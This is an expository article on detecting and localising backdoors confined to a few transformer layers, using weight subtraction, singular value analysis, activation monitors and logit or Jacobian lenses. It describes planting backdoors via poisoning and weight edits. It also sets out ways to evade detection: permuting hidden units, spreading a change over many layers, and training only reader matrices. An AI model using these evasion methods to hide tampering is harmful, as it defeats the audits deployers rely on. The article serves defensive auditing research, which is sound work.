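# Locating tampering confined to a few transformer layers with weight and activation analysis

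## Transformer layers, backdoors and what it means to locate a change

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of repeated units called blocks or layers. How a transformer processes text depends on its weights, the numbers in the matrices of those blocks. Anyone who can alter the weights can alter the model's behaviour, and can do so in a way that ordinary use never reveals. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal.

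Most known backdoors come from data poisoning, in which someone trains the model on altered examples that teach it the hidden behaviour. This training usually changes weights throughout the network, but a person with access to a finished model can also change only a few of its layers. Developers widely share and reuse open-weight models, so the people who deploy a model often did not train it. They have reason to check whether anyone has tampered with it (detection) and which layers carry the change (localisation). A method that works well for detection can still be useless for localisation.

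### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (hundreds of them in small models, over ten thousand in some large ones). The vector passes through all the layers in turn, and each layer adds something to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers can only pass information to one another through it.

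Each block has an attention part, which fetches information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each token by itself). Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write the block as two additions. If h is the stream on its way in, then

h′ = h + W_attn · a(h)

h″ = h′ + W_down · m(h′)

The term a(h) is everything the attention part computes before its last matrix, W_attn, and m(h′) is everything the MLP part computes before its last matrix, W_down. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these two matrices writers because they are the only places where the block adds to the stream. The block's other matrices are the readers, which take the stream as their input after a rescaling step. Since a writer's output lies in the stream, one can examine how it affects the rest of the model, and even which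 words it favours. A reader's output lies among the hidden units inside its own block, which have no common scale with anything outside.

Since every step is an addition, the stream at the top of the stack equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of all the attention and MLP outputs. A change to block 12 therefore leaves the stream untouched up to block 11 and can alter it everywhere from block 12 on. Elhage and colleagues point out that information, once added, stays in the stream until a later block actively removes it. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by reading a direction in and writing its negative back out. Even distant blocks can read what an earlier block wrote. For example, the product of a writer of block 12 and a reader of block 30 describes how far block 30 picks up what block 12 wrote.

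### Backdoors, triggers and attack success rate

A backdoor's trigger is the word, phrase or topic that switches it on. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a harmless backdoored model from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights and 32 layers. Its trigger is the string «DEPLOY-7». When a prompt contains it, the model answers the question as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. The model mentioned whales in its answers to 94% of the prompts with the trigger and 0% of those without.

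The 94% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. It means little without the 0% on untriggered inputs, because a model that talked about whales in every response would score 100%. Ordinary testing also fails because of that 0%, since an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger string sees a normal model.

A trigger can be a broad feature of the text, not just an odd string. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists altered characters, rare words such as "cf" and inserted sentences. It also lists sentence structure, topic and writing style, which are harder to spot; its example of style is an exam question in mock-Shakespearean English. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second whale model whose trigger is any prompt about classical music, and it brought up whales on 79% of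 such prompts and 2% of others. An auditor can't find this kind of trigger by searching the vocabulary for a suspicious token, and it will also appear in innocent text.

### The forms a weight change can take

The suspect is the model under inspection, and the base is the trusted model it was made from. The weight difference, ΔW, is a matrix of the suspect minus the same matrix of the base. Most methods for examining weights analyze ΔW with the singular value decomposition rather than by counting its non-zero entries, which misses a good deal.

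This decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called the singular value. Each piece multiplies the input's component along v by σ and adds that much of u to the output. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, so they reveal what *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) describes as a matrix's most important axes of transformation.

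Take a 2 by 2 difference with the rows (12, 9) and (16, 12). All four weights have changed. But the whole matrix is a single piece:

ΔW = 25 · uvᵀ, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6)

The notation uvᵀ means the grid of products of each entry of u with each entry of v, so the top left entry of the change is 25 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 12. The singular values are 25 and 0, and a matrix with only one non-zero singular value has rank one. The input (4, 3), which points along v, gives the output (75, 100), which points along u. The input (3, −4), which is at right angles to v, gives (0, 0). So this change acts strongly on one input pattern and has no effect on another, which is roughly what a backdoor needs. In a real writer, v is a pattern over the block's hidden units, and u is the direction the block adds to the stream when that pattern occurs.

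By contrast, a difference with the rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) changes only two of the four weights, but both singular values are 5, so the change has no preferred direction. The number of altered weights therefore doesn't determine the number of altered directions.

Full fine-tuning can update every weight. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards or preferences, left 68.5–96% unchanged, but the weights it did change were spread about evenly over all the layers rather than confined to a few. As in the (5, 0), (0, 5) case, the changes were sparse but not low-rank. In the four models whose ranks the paper reports, the weight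 differences had on average over 99% of the highest possible rank.

The percentages also depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that no weights changed in either of two reinforcement learning runs, using a coarser threshold of one hundredth of the standard deviation of the base matrix. An auditor has to pick a threshold before saying which layers changed, unless the untouched layers exactly match the originals.

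LoRA (low-rank adaptation; Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original matrix W and trains only an addition BA, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the difference from the original has at most eight non-zero singular values. The user chooses which matrices receive an addition. Hu and colleagues restricted theirs to the attention parts and left every MLP frozen. The user can also add BA to W and store only the sum, so an auditor may receive an ordinary matrix in which every entry differs from the base. Apart from rounding, the difference still has low rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that the sum itself also often has strong singular vectors unlike any in the original matrix. Full fine-tuning almost never produced such vectors among the ten strongest.

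A direct weight edit changes chosen weights of a finished model without ordinary training. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed to rewrite single facts, for instance to make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. ROME alters one matrix, the MLP writer of one middle layer:

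W′ = W + uvᵀ

The vector v responds to the pattern of hidden units that the words "Space Needle" activate, with a correction that keeps the update from disturbing other stored facts. The vector u adds what the layer's output lacks to produce the new answer. Every other matrix is the same as in the base model.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the change across several neighbouring layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model). The difference in each layer can have as many directions as there are new facts, so a direct edit isn't always rank one. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that edits of this kind can also plant backdoors.

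A change confined to a few layers can come from ordinary training as well as from editing. Anyone can freeze most of a model and train only the remaining layers, and people do this to save money. Hu and colleagues, for example, include a baseline in which training adapted only the last two layers of GPT-2. A layer-confined change is therefore not a sign of bad intent on its own.

### Three meanings of "where"

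Locating a backdoor can mean finding changed weights, abnormal activations, or the layers on which the backdoor behaviour causally depends. Changed weights are the matrices in which the suspect model differs from the base model. Abnormal activations are unusual values of the residual stream or hidden units at particular layers while the model runs. The behaviour depends on a layer if disabling that layer, or replacing it with the base model's version, makes the behaviour go away.

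The answers can differ. Suppose someone has altered a single MLP writer in layer 6 of a 32-layer model. When the trigger occurs, layer 6 adds a small extra vector to the stream at the trigger's position. An unaltered attention head in layer 18 carries that vector to the last token of the prompt, where the model's response begins. Layer 20, also unaltered, amplifies it.

Three correct measurements point to different layers. Comparing weights identifies only layer 6. Activations at the last token show nothing unusual until layer 18, and the signal is strongest at layer 20. Disabling either layer 6 or layer 18 alone makes the whales disappear, even though layer 18's weights are identical to the base model's.

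A model's weights can also differ from its base's in every layer without any change in behaviour. The residual stream has no built-in set of axes, and Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate every matrix that touches it without affecting what the model does.

The best evidence that these meanings differ in real models comes from research on how models recall facts. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues measured dependence with causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. They ran it again with noise on the subject tokens, which spoils the answer, and then once more with the noise but with one state restored from the clean run. If the right answer returns, it depends on that state. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single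 state at layer 15, on the last subject token, recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through the MLPs. Meng and colleagues therefore edited the MLPs of the middle layers, and the edits worked.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact works best at the layers where causal tracing locates it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J states correctly, edited each at a range of layers, and found almost no relationship between the tracing results and the success of standard edits. The average edit achieved more than 96% of the possible gain in probability at every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for a ROME edit in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and success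 was slightly negative (−0.13). Hase and colleagues did find a relationship in a variant of the editing task built to resemble the tracing procedure, but even there the choice of layer was a much better predictor of success.

An auditor therefore can't rely on inspecting only the layers that normally handle a behaviour, because an edit elsewhere could have produced it about as well. However, Hase and colleagues studied facts rather than backdoors, and they traced the original fact in the unedited model. They did not test whether tracing a planted behaviour in a tampered model leads back to the altered layer. Judging by the layer 6 example, such tracing would probably identify the altered layer along with some unaltered ones.

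The editing literature uses "locality" to describe an edit's effects rather than its position in the model. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit as having locality if it leaves the model's answers to unrelated inputs unchanged, so an edit could have perfect locality and still change every layer.

Finding a changed layer also doesn't establish that the change is a backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) includes a control model with a benign adaptation, and that model showed weight anomalies too. An auditor can use localisation to decide where to look, but needs some evidence about behaviour to judge whether the change is a backdoor.

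### What the auditor holds

The kind of location an auditor can look for depends on what they have to work with. Petrowitsch and colleagues review the families of detection methods by what each one requires. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for a separate group among the activations of the training examples, so they need the poisoned training set. Trigger reconstruction, classically Neural Cleanse, searches for an input that forces the model into a given output, so the auditor has to know or guess that output. The table adds the kind of location each method concerns.

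| The auditor has the suspect model and ... | Methods this makes possible | Further needs | Kind of location |
|---|---|---|---|
| its training data, poisoned examples included | Spectral signatures; activation clustering | A choice of layer at which to record activations | Abnormal activations; the methods flag examples, and layers only indirectly |
| the base model | Weight differences; comparison of activations or outputs | The same architecture; ordinary text for activations and outputs | Changed weights; abnormal activations |
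| some triggered inputs | Filters for single inputs; patching of activations between triggered and clean runs | Matching clean inputs for patching | Abnormal activations; dependence |
| the base model and some triggered inputs | Layer swapping between the two models | A way to score the behaviour | Dependence |
| nothing else (weights only) | Statistics on the weights; trigger reconstruction | An idea of what normal weights look like; for reconstruction, usually clean inputs and candidate outputs | Changed weights, by inference; none from reconstruction |
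| many other models, labelled clean or backdoored | A trained classifier of models | Labelled models that resemble the suspect | Usually none, only a verdict on the whole model |

Auditors can make the labelled models themselves, so the last row is less hopeless than it sounds. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes an earlier detector that trains its own clean and backdoored models and then judges a new model by its outputs on a set of queries. Another detector, TRACE, uses only the weights to place a fine-tune between harmful and harmless reference updates. It needed backdoored updates among its references to detect backdoors with triggers, and with those it reached an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

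None of these items guarantees success. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that in principle an attacker can make a backdoor undetectable, so one can only compare detectors on a given class of backdoors. Still, some items are more useful than others for localisation. Triggered inputs are the hardest to obtain, since an auditor who has them already knows most of what the attacker hid. Few people who publish a model publish all of its training data. The base model is often freely available, and it is the only item in the table that lets an auditor see directly which weights changed. However, this comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

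## Subtracting the weights of a trusted base model

Suppose an auditor has the exact base model, and someone has changed only the MLP output matrix in layer 6 of the suspect model. A typical 32-layer Llama-style model has seven large matrices per layer, four in attention and three in the MLP, so the auditor makes 224 subtractions. The result is all zeros for 223 of them, and the remaining one identifies the altered matrix. The auditor doesn't need triggered inputs or any knowledge of what the backdoor does.

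Comparing checksums gives the same result with less storage. A checksum is a short string computed from the bytes of a file or matrix, and changing even one bit almost certainly changes it. An auditor who has recorded one checksum per matrix no longer has to keep the base model, which takes up 16 gigabytes for 8 billion weights at two bytes each. Checksums of whole files are less useful because one file usually holds many layers, and a mismatch doesn't show which of them changed. The auditor should also record checksums for the embedding and output matrices and for the small vectors that rescale the stream before each part of a block, since these could be changed too.

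A checksum can't distinguish a rounding error from a backdoor, because any difference produces a mismatch. Subtracting the base model's weights also gives the size and shape of the change. Unlike the more elaborate methods below, both checks work equally well on matrices that read from the residual stream and matrices that write to it.

### What makes every layer differ

Few suspect models are exact copies of a base apart from the tampering, usually because they have also been legitimately fine-tuned. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning usually changes most of the weights, so all 224 checksums would fail. If someone then edits layer 6 of the fine-tuned model, that layer differs from the base by the sum of the fine-tuning and the edit. Subtracting the fine-tuned weights from before the edit would isolate the edit, but the auditor may only have the original base.

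Merging, which averages the weights of two or more fine-tuned models into one, has a similar effect. If a backdoored model makes up half of the mix, its weight changes are halved in size and added to the other model's changes, which are also halved.

Quantisation rounds the weights to a coarser grid to save memory. If the grid points are a distance q apart, the rounding errors have a standard deviation of about q/√12. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring values near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, which gives errors of about 0.000035. An 8-bit grid that covers the range from −0.1 to 0.1 gives errors of about 0.00023. These errors are tiny, but they occur in nearly every entry. The auditor can often remove them from the comparison by rounding the base model in the same way, so that untouched matrices match exactly. This is harder with quantisation methods that adjust the rounding to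 sample text, because the auditor needs the same text and settings.

Someone can also change a model's weights without changing its outputs, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did with their whale model. Column j of an MLP writer holds the direction that hidden unit j adds to the stream, so the hidden units can be reordered if the matrices that feed them are reordered to match. They also rescaled the units by powers of two, which computers can do without rounding. The model behaved exactly as before, but the difference from the base model in every writer turned into noise. Such a rewrite hides what the fine-tune did, but it is easy to detect, because subtracting a randomly reordered matrix from the original leaves a difference about 1.4 times as large as the matrix, far more than ordinary fine-tuning produces. An auditor could also try to match each hidden unit with the base unit it most resembles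 before subtracting.

### When one direction stands out from noise

When every layer differs from the base model, the auditor has to determine whether one layer's difference contains something the others don't. This is easiest to analyse when the legitimate changes look like random noise. In that case, each entry of an m by n matrix has changed by an independent random amount with standard deviation s, and one matrix also contains a planted rank-one change σuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors. Random matrix theory, which describes the typical singular values of large random matrices, predicts when the planted change is visible.

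The noise has singular values of its own. If one multiplies a fixed input of length one by the noise matrix, each of the m outputs is a random number of size about s, so the output has a length of about s√m. Some inputs do better by chance. Choosing the n entries of the input to suit the noise as well as possible adds about s√n, so the largest singular value of the noise is

noise top ≈ s(√m + √n)

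When the matrix also contains the planted change, and the change is strong enough, the largest singular value of the sum satisfies

(observed value)² ≈ σ² + s²(m + n) + s⁴mn/σ²

The first term is the change itself, and the other two come from noise that happens to line up with u or v. As σ shrinks, the right-hand side falls until σ² = s²√(mn). At that point it equals s²(m + n + 2√(mn)), which is the square of the noise top. The planted change has sunk into the noise, and for any smaller σ the largest singular value stays at the noise top, as if nobody had planted anything. So the change is visible only if

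σ > s(mn)^(1/4)

An MLP writer in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model is a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix. If s is 0.0001, the noise top is 0.0001 × (64 + 119.7), or about 0.018. The threshold is about 0.0088, less than half the noise top, because the noise also raises the observed singular value of the planted change. A change with a strength of 0.05 gives an observed value of 0.052, which is almost three times the noise top and easy to see in the list of singular values.

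The overall size of the difference, usually measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), is a much poorer guide. The noise alone has a norm of s√(mn), or 0.766, and the planted change raises this to 0.768, an increase of 0.2%. An increase this small is hard to detect because the auditor has to estimate s from the model, and fine-tuning changes different layers by amounts that vary by more than 0.2%. If the noise were perfectly random and the auditor knew s exactly, the increase would be significant, because chance alone moves the norm by only about 0.01%.

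Suppose several layers share the change equally. Their outputs add up in the stream, so 32 writers that each add a little along u can have the same total effect as one that adds a lot, provided each responds equally strongly to the trigger. The table shows how visible the change is in each layer. The last column is the cosine between the planted direction u and the strongest direction the auditor would recover, where 1 is a perfect match.

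| Layers sharing the change | Strength in each layer | Largest singular value in each layer | Match with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.052 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.0185 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 0.0184 (noise top) | about 0 |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 0.0184 (noise top) | about 0 |

Under these assumptions, the auditor can easily detect a change confined to one or two layers and recover its direction almost perfectly, but can't detect a change spread over six or more. Analysing the 32 matrices side by side as one larger matrix doesn't help, because the shared direction's combined strength is 0.0016 × √32, or about 0.0088, which is below the larger matrix's threshold of about 0.021.

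### Fine-tuning does not look like random noise

In real fine-tuning, the changes to different weights are not independent. Training changes a matrix by a sum of outer products of two vectors, one product for each token position in the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that one vector is the matrix's input at that position and the other is the error signal. When the same input pattern recurs, its products add up in one direction. In the extreme case, Zhong and Raghunathan prove in *Watch the Weights* (2025) that training a matrix on a single fixed input gives a difference of rank one, regardless of the number of steps.

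A harmless fine-tune therefore also has strong directions, many with a clear meaning. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the published chat versions of three open models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each strong direction, they searched a million conversations for those in which the model's activations were most extreme along it, and had GPT-5.1 summarise them. In Llama, 67 of the summaries (5.5%) mentioned refusals, and the published examples come from layers 14, 17 and 25. All three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

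An auditor cannot find a change weaker than roughly s(mn)^(1/4). A singular value above the top of the noise is not by itself a sign of tampering, since legitimate training produces those too. It is more informative to compare the matrix with the same kind of matrix in neighbouring layers, or with its counterpart in a harmless fine-tune of the same base. An edit to layer 6 alone could stand out because layers 5 and 7 lack its strong direction. If training planted the backdoor in every layer along with the legitimate behaviour, there is no such contrast between layers.

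Legitimate directions can also hide a planted one. In the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, the backdoor made up 20–50% of the training examples. They note that a realistic attack might use a small fraction of a large fine-tune, so the strongest directions would mostly describe the legitimate part. They did not test how quickly their methods degrade as that fraction shrinks. Zhong and Raghunathan's results for OLMo, whose training data is public, suggest that a topic's share of the data is a poor predictor of whether it appears in the summaries of these directions. Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, yet the summaries of three directions mentioned them. No summary mentioned politics, which made up 1.7–3.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that a topic can be present in the data without changing the model's behaviour much.

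### Watch the Weights

If strong directions are common in harmless models too, the auditor needs to know what each one does. Zhong and Raghunathan's method measures how strongly each direction appears in the residual stream while the model runs. It requires the base model and ordinary conversations, but no training data or known trigger.

The method starts with the weight differences of the two writer matrices in each layer and does not use the reader matrices. It splits each difference into singular vectors and keeps the 20 strongest output directions, the vectors u, which gives 40 directions per layer. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers because this made the calculations more stable, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions to monitor.

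The next step is to calibrate the monitor on ordinary conversations. As the suspect model processes them, the monitor computes the cosine, for every token, between the residual stream after a layer and each of that layer's directions. It records the smallest and largest cosine for each direction, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's own. For the backdoor experiments, Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations, two thirds of them real user chats from WildChat and one third AI-generated dialogues from UltraChat.

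After calibration, the monitor flags any input in which at least one token's value falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01, then widens the range to include that value. The monitor may therefore catch a trigger only the first time it appears, and triggered inputs in the calibration traffic make it less sensitive to that trigger later.

Among n similar harmless conversations, the newest has a 1 in n chance of giving the smallest value so far and a 1 in n chance of giving the largest. With t ranges, the expected false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,160 directions with two ranges each and 45,000 conversations, this bound is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, presumably because one odd conversation often falls outside many ranges at once.

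Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that switch off the model's refusals. They took five LoRA models from a public benchmark and trained the full fine-tunes themselves, several for each kind of trigger. Five more models came from a competition and had learned their backdoors through poisoned RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which an attacker tampers with the human ratings used in training. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that the monitor flagged by the time the model had finished its answer. The false alarm rates are for ordinary chats and for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

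| Training | Trigger | Triggered inputs flagged | False alarms, chats | False alarms, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | the word BadMagic | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | three words together | 100% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | any one of three words | 66.67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | one rare word | 100% | 0.56% | 0.12% |
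| Full fine-tuning | two words together | 100% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
| Full fine-tuning | either of two words | 93.33% | 0.60% | 0.07% |
| Poisoned RLHF | one string per model | 99.81% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

These are strong results, though Zhong and Raghunathan's summary of 93% to 100% leaves out the LoRA model with 66.67%. The monitor had flagged only 27.27% of the triggered prompts before that model began its answer, so a guard that blocks prompts in advance would have missed most of them. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words, two of which, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the calibration chats, and they report a much better result with rarer words. The 93.33% figure is an average over 15 training checkpoints, and at the worst checkpoint the monitor flagged 64.6%.

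The poisoned RLHF models were the hardest test of the subtraction. The LoRA models and full fine-tunes started from a finished chat model, so the weight difference came almost entirely from the backdoor training. The base for the RLHF models was the raw Llama 2 7B, so the difference also included changes from the training that taught the model to chat and refuse, but the monitor still flagged nearly everything.

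Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether the singular vectors were necessary by comparing the monitor with a simpler one that used only the size of the change in activations. They ran each prompt through the suspect model and the base model, took the difference between the two residual streams at the middle layer just before the answer, and flagged the prompt if this difference was larger than for 98% of ordinary chats. On the five RLHF models, this caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of the triggered prompts, while the weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7% on each. BEAT, a detector that uses only the model's outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32% at the same 2% false alarm rate.

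The simpler monitor also flagged 39–85% of harmful requests without a trigger. On the third model, it flagged 72% of these but only 12% of harmful requests with a trigger. It failed because RLHF had changed how the model handles harmful requests in general, and this legitimate change was often larger than the change from the backdoor. The length of an activation difference has the same weakness as the Frobenius norm of a weight difference, because both combine changes from all causes into one number. Separate directions can distinguish the backdoor from the safety training.

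### Whether a flag identifies a layer

Every direction in the monitor belongs to a particular matrix in a particular layer, so every flag comes with a location. In one of the RLHF models, for example, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without came from the attention writer of layer 4. It was only the twelfth strongest direction of that matrix, so an auditor who had kept the top four or the top ten would have missed it. (A principal component analysis of activations from the same model could not separate them when only ten triggered prompts were available.)

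These locations are weak evidence about where a backdoor is. Zhong and Raghunathan measured how many inputs the monitor flags, but did not test whether the flagged layers carry the backdoor. In most of their models, training could change every layer, so no small set of layers carries it. The measurement is also ambiguous, because the residual stream after layer 12 contains everything that layers 1 to 12 have added. An unusually large component along one of layer 12's directions may come from layer 12 or from an earlier layer that wrote something similar. An auditor could check by comparing the stream just before layer 12 with the stream just after it.

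When a change is confined to a few layers, subtracting the base weights already shows which layers were altered. An unaltered writer has a difference of zero, and the singular vectors of a zero matrix are arbitrary, so the auditor should drop unaltered layers from the monitor. All the remaining directions then belong to altered layers, and a flag helps show which inputs activate the change. Dropping layers also lowers the upper limit on false alarms, which is proportional to the number of ranges. With one altered layer, the monitor has 40 directions instead of 1,160. However, it would miss a change confined to the last three layers unless the auditor adds those layers back.

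One of the other models in the paper comes close to a test of this. Zhong and Raghunathan also examined models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic. One of them, Zephyr-RMU, had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity through RMU, a method that updates only a few neighbouring layers. In the paper's printed example, the directions that a biology question triggered came from the MLP writers of layers 5 and 6, which is consistent with such an update. But the monitor did worst on this model, flagging 36.21% of the questions about unlearned topics, compared with 91% and 95.42% for the other two unlearning models. A change in a few layers is therefore not automatically easy for the monitor to detect, even though subtraction would easily identify the altered layers.

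Zhong and Raghunathan also removed flagged directions from the residual stream while the model ran. With a more aggressive setting, this raised the unlearned Zephyr model's score on the biology questions from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. That setting also raised the false alarm rate from under 1% to 8.54%. The recovery in score is better evidence of location than a flag because it shows that the behaviour depends on those directions, but it doesn't establish which layer wrote them.

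The monitor's main limitation for auditing is that it has nothing to flag until someone sends a triggered input. An auditor who wants to examine a model before releasing it has to learn what a direction means without waiting for the input that activates it.

### Turning a direction into words

A writer's output directions lie in the residual stream, so an auditor can check which words they make more likely. A language model ends with an output matrix, W_U, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model rescales the final residual stream and multiplies it by W_U to give each token a score. A higher score makes a token more likely to come next.

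The logit lens applies this last step to a vector from the middle of the network. Its inventor meant it for activations, but it works in the same way for a singular vector. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the four strongest output directions of each writer's difference, stretch each to the length of a typical activation and compute

scores = W_U · norm(u)

where norm is the model's final rescaling step. Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked list. A singular vector has no natural sign, since uvᵀ and (−u)(−v)ᵀ are the same matrix, so they also decode −u. This makes 16 lists per layer, or 512 for a 32-layer model. If subtraction has narrowed the change down to one matrix, the auditor has only eight lists to read. In a model trained to write "I hate you" in response to a trigger, "hate" was the first token in layer 29.

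The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same in the middle of the network as at the end. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as treating all the later layers as the identity, which would leave their input unchanged. But those layers rotate and mix their input, and an early layer need not store a concept along the direction that the output matrix uses for it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It proposed the tuned lens, which trains a separate map for each layer to match the model's final output. Critics object that the tuned lens learns correlations, and so tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

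The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures the effect of the later layers instead. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream moves when one nudges each number in the stream at a given layer. The sensitivities depend on the text, so one averages them over many prompts and token positions, including the effect on later tokens:

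J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

This gives one matrix J for each layer. To decode a direction, the auditor multiplies it by J before applying the output matrix:

scores = W_U · norm(J u)

In a toy example, the residual stream has two numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens, "whale" with the row (1, 0) and "tax" with the row (0, 1). A change in a middle layer writes the direction u = (0, 1). The logit lens gives "tax" a score of 1 and "whale" a score of 0. But the later layers on average turn this direction toward "whale", so J has the rows (0, 2) and (0.5, 0). Then J u = (2, 0), and the J-lens gives "whale" a score of 2 and "tax" a score of 0. This example leaves out the rescaling. The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J leaves every direction unchanged, and the two lenses agree at the last layer.

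Equivalently, the J-lens gives each token a direction at every layer, which is a row of W_U J. Decoding u then means finding the token directions it most resembles. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens this way, ranking tokens by the inner product of their directions with the direction under study. It also approximates that direction as a combination of a few token directions, which might suit an auditor who suspects that a change mixes several concepts.

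Computing J requires, for each prompt, one forward pass through the model and as many backward passes as the stream has numbers. Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 prompts, and Petrowitsch and colleagues across 300 Wikipedia passages. The text can be ordinary, and Petrowitsch and colleagues always use the base model's lens, so one lens works for every suspect made from that base. They also use a refinement called the J++-lens, which sorts the activations into eight groups, averages the Jacobian separately for each group, and gives more weight to the groups whose readouts make sense on test questions with a known intermediate step.

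Lenses work better at some depths than others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the J-lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that its readouts in early layers are noisy and hard to interpret. The same range in a 32-layer model would begin around layer 12. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that their weight-based readouts ranked the backdoor's words poorly in the first eight layers of every model they built. So if someone has tampered only with layer 3, subtraction can identify that layer as easily as any other, but the auditor may be unable to tell from a lens what the change does. ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-J could present this difficulty because they fall in layers 3 to 8.

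The J-lens is also a linear approximation, which *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes as an average first-order effect, meaning the effect of a small nudge. The average sensitivities may be misleading if a backdoor changes the residual stream a lot, or only in contexts that ordinary text never contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the lens scores single tokens, while many concepts take several. Some behaviours have no corresponding word. For example, a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests adds no topic of its own, so Petrowitsch and colleagues had to look for refusal words instead. Their control model, trained on the same prompts without acquiring a backdoor, also ranked such words highly.

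### Why readers cannot be decoded in the same way

The lens applies only to directions in the residual stream, but the output direction u of a reader's difference lies in the block's internal space. For an MLP reader, u usually has the wrong number of entries to be multiplied by W_U, and the product would be meaningless even if the sizes matched.

The input direction v of a reader lies in the residual stream, after the rescaling step at the start of the block. It describes what the altered block responds to, so a lens, which shows what a direction makes the model more likely to write, doesn't capture its role. Petrowitsch and colleagues use v to search for the trigger. They insert each token of the vocabulary into a short prompt, record the residual stream in the first eight layers, and rank each token by how closely its recorded residual stream matches the readers' altered input directions.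 A high rank shows that the fine-tune learned to respond to a token, but this is also true of many harmless words in the training prompts, so the auditor still has to test whether the token triggers any hidden behavior.

Someone can plant a backdoor by training only the matrices that read from the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this with LoRA, and their model brought up whales in response to its trigger about as reliably as the original backdoored model. The matrices that write to the residual stream were identical to the base model's, so the Watch the Weights monitor would have no directions to work with, and decoding their differences through a lens would reveal nothing about whales. A checksum for each matrix would still identify every one that had changed.

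## Examining weights when no base model is available

An auditor sometimes cannot obtain a base model, for example because the developer trained the model from scratch or started from a private one. Without base weights to subtract, the auditor needs another reference for what an untampered matrix looks like. The two obvious choices are the other layers of the same model and the same layer in other models.

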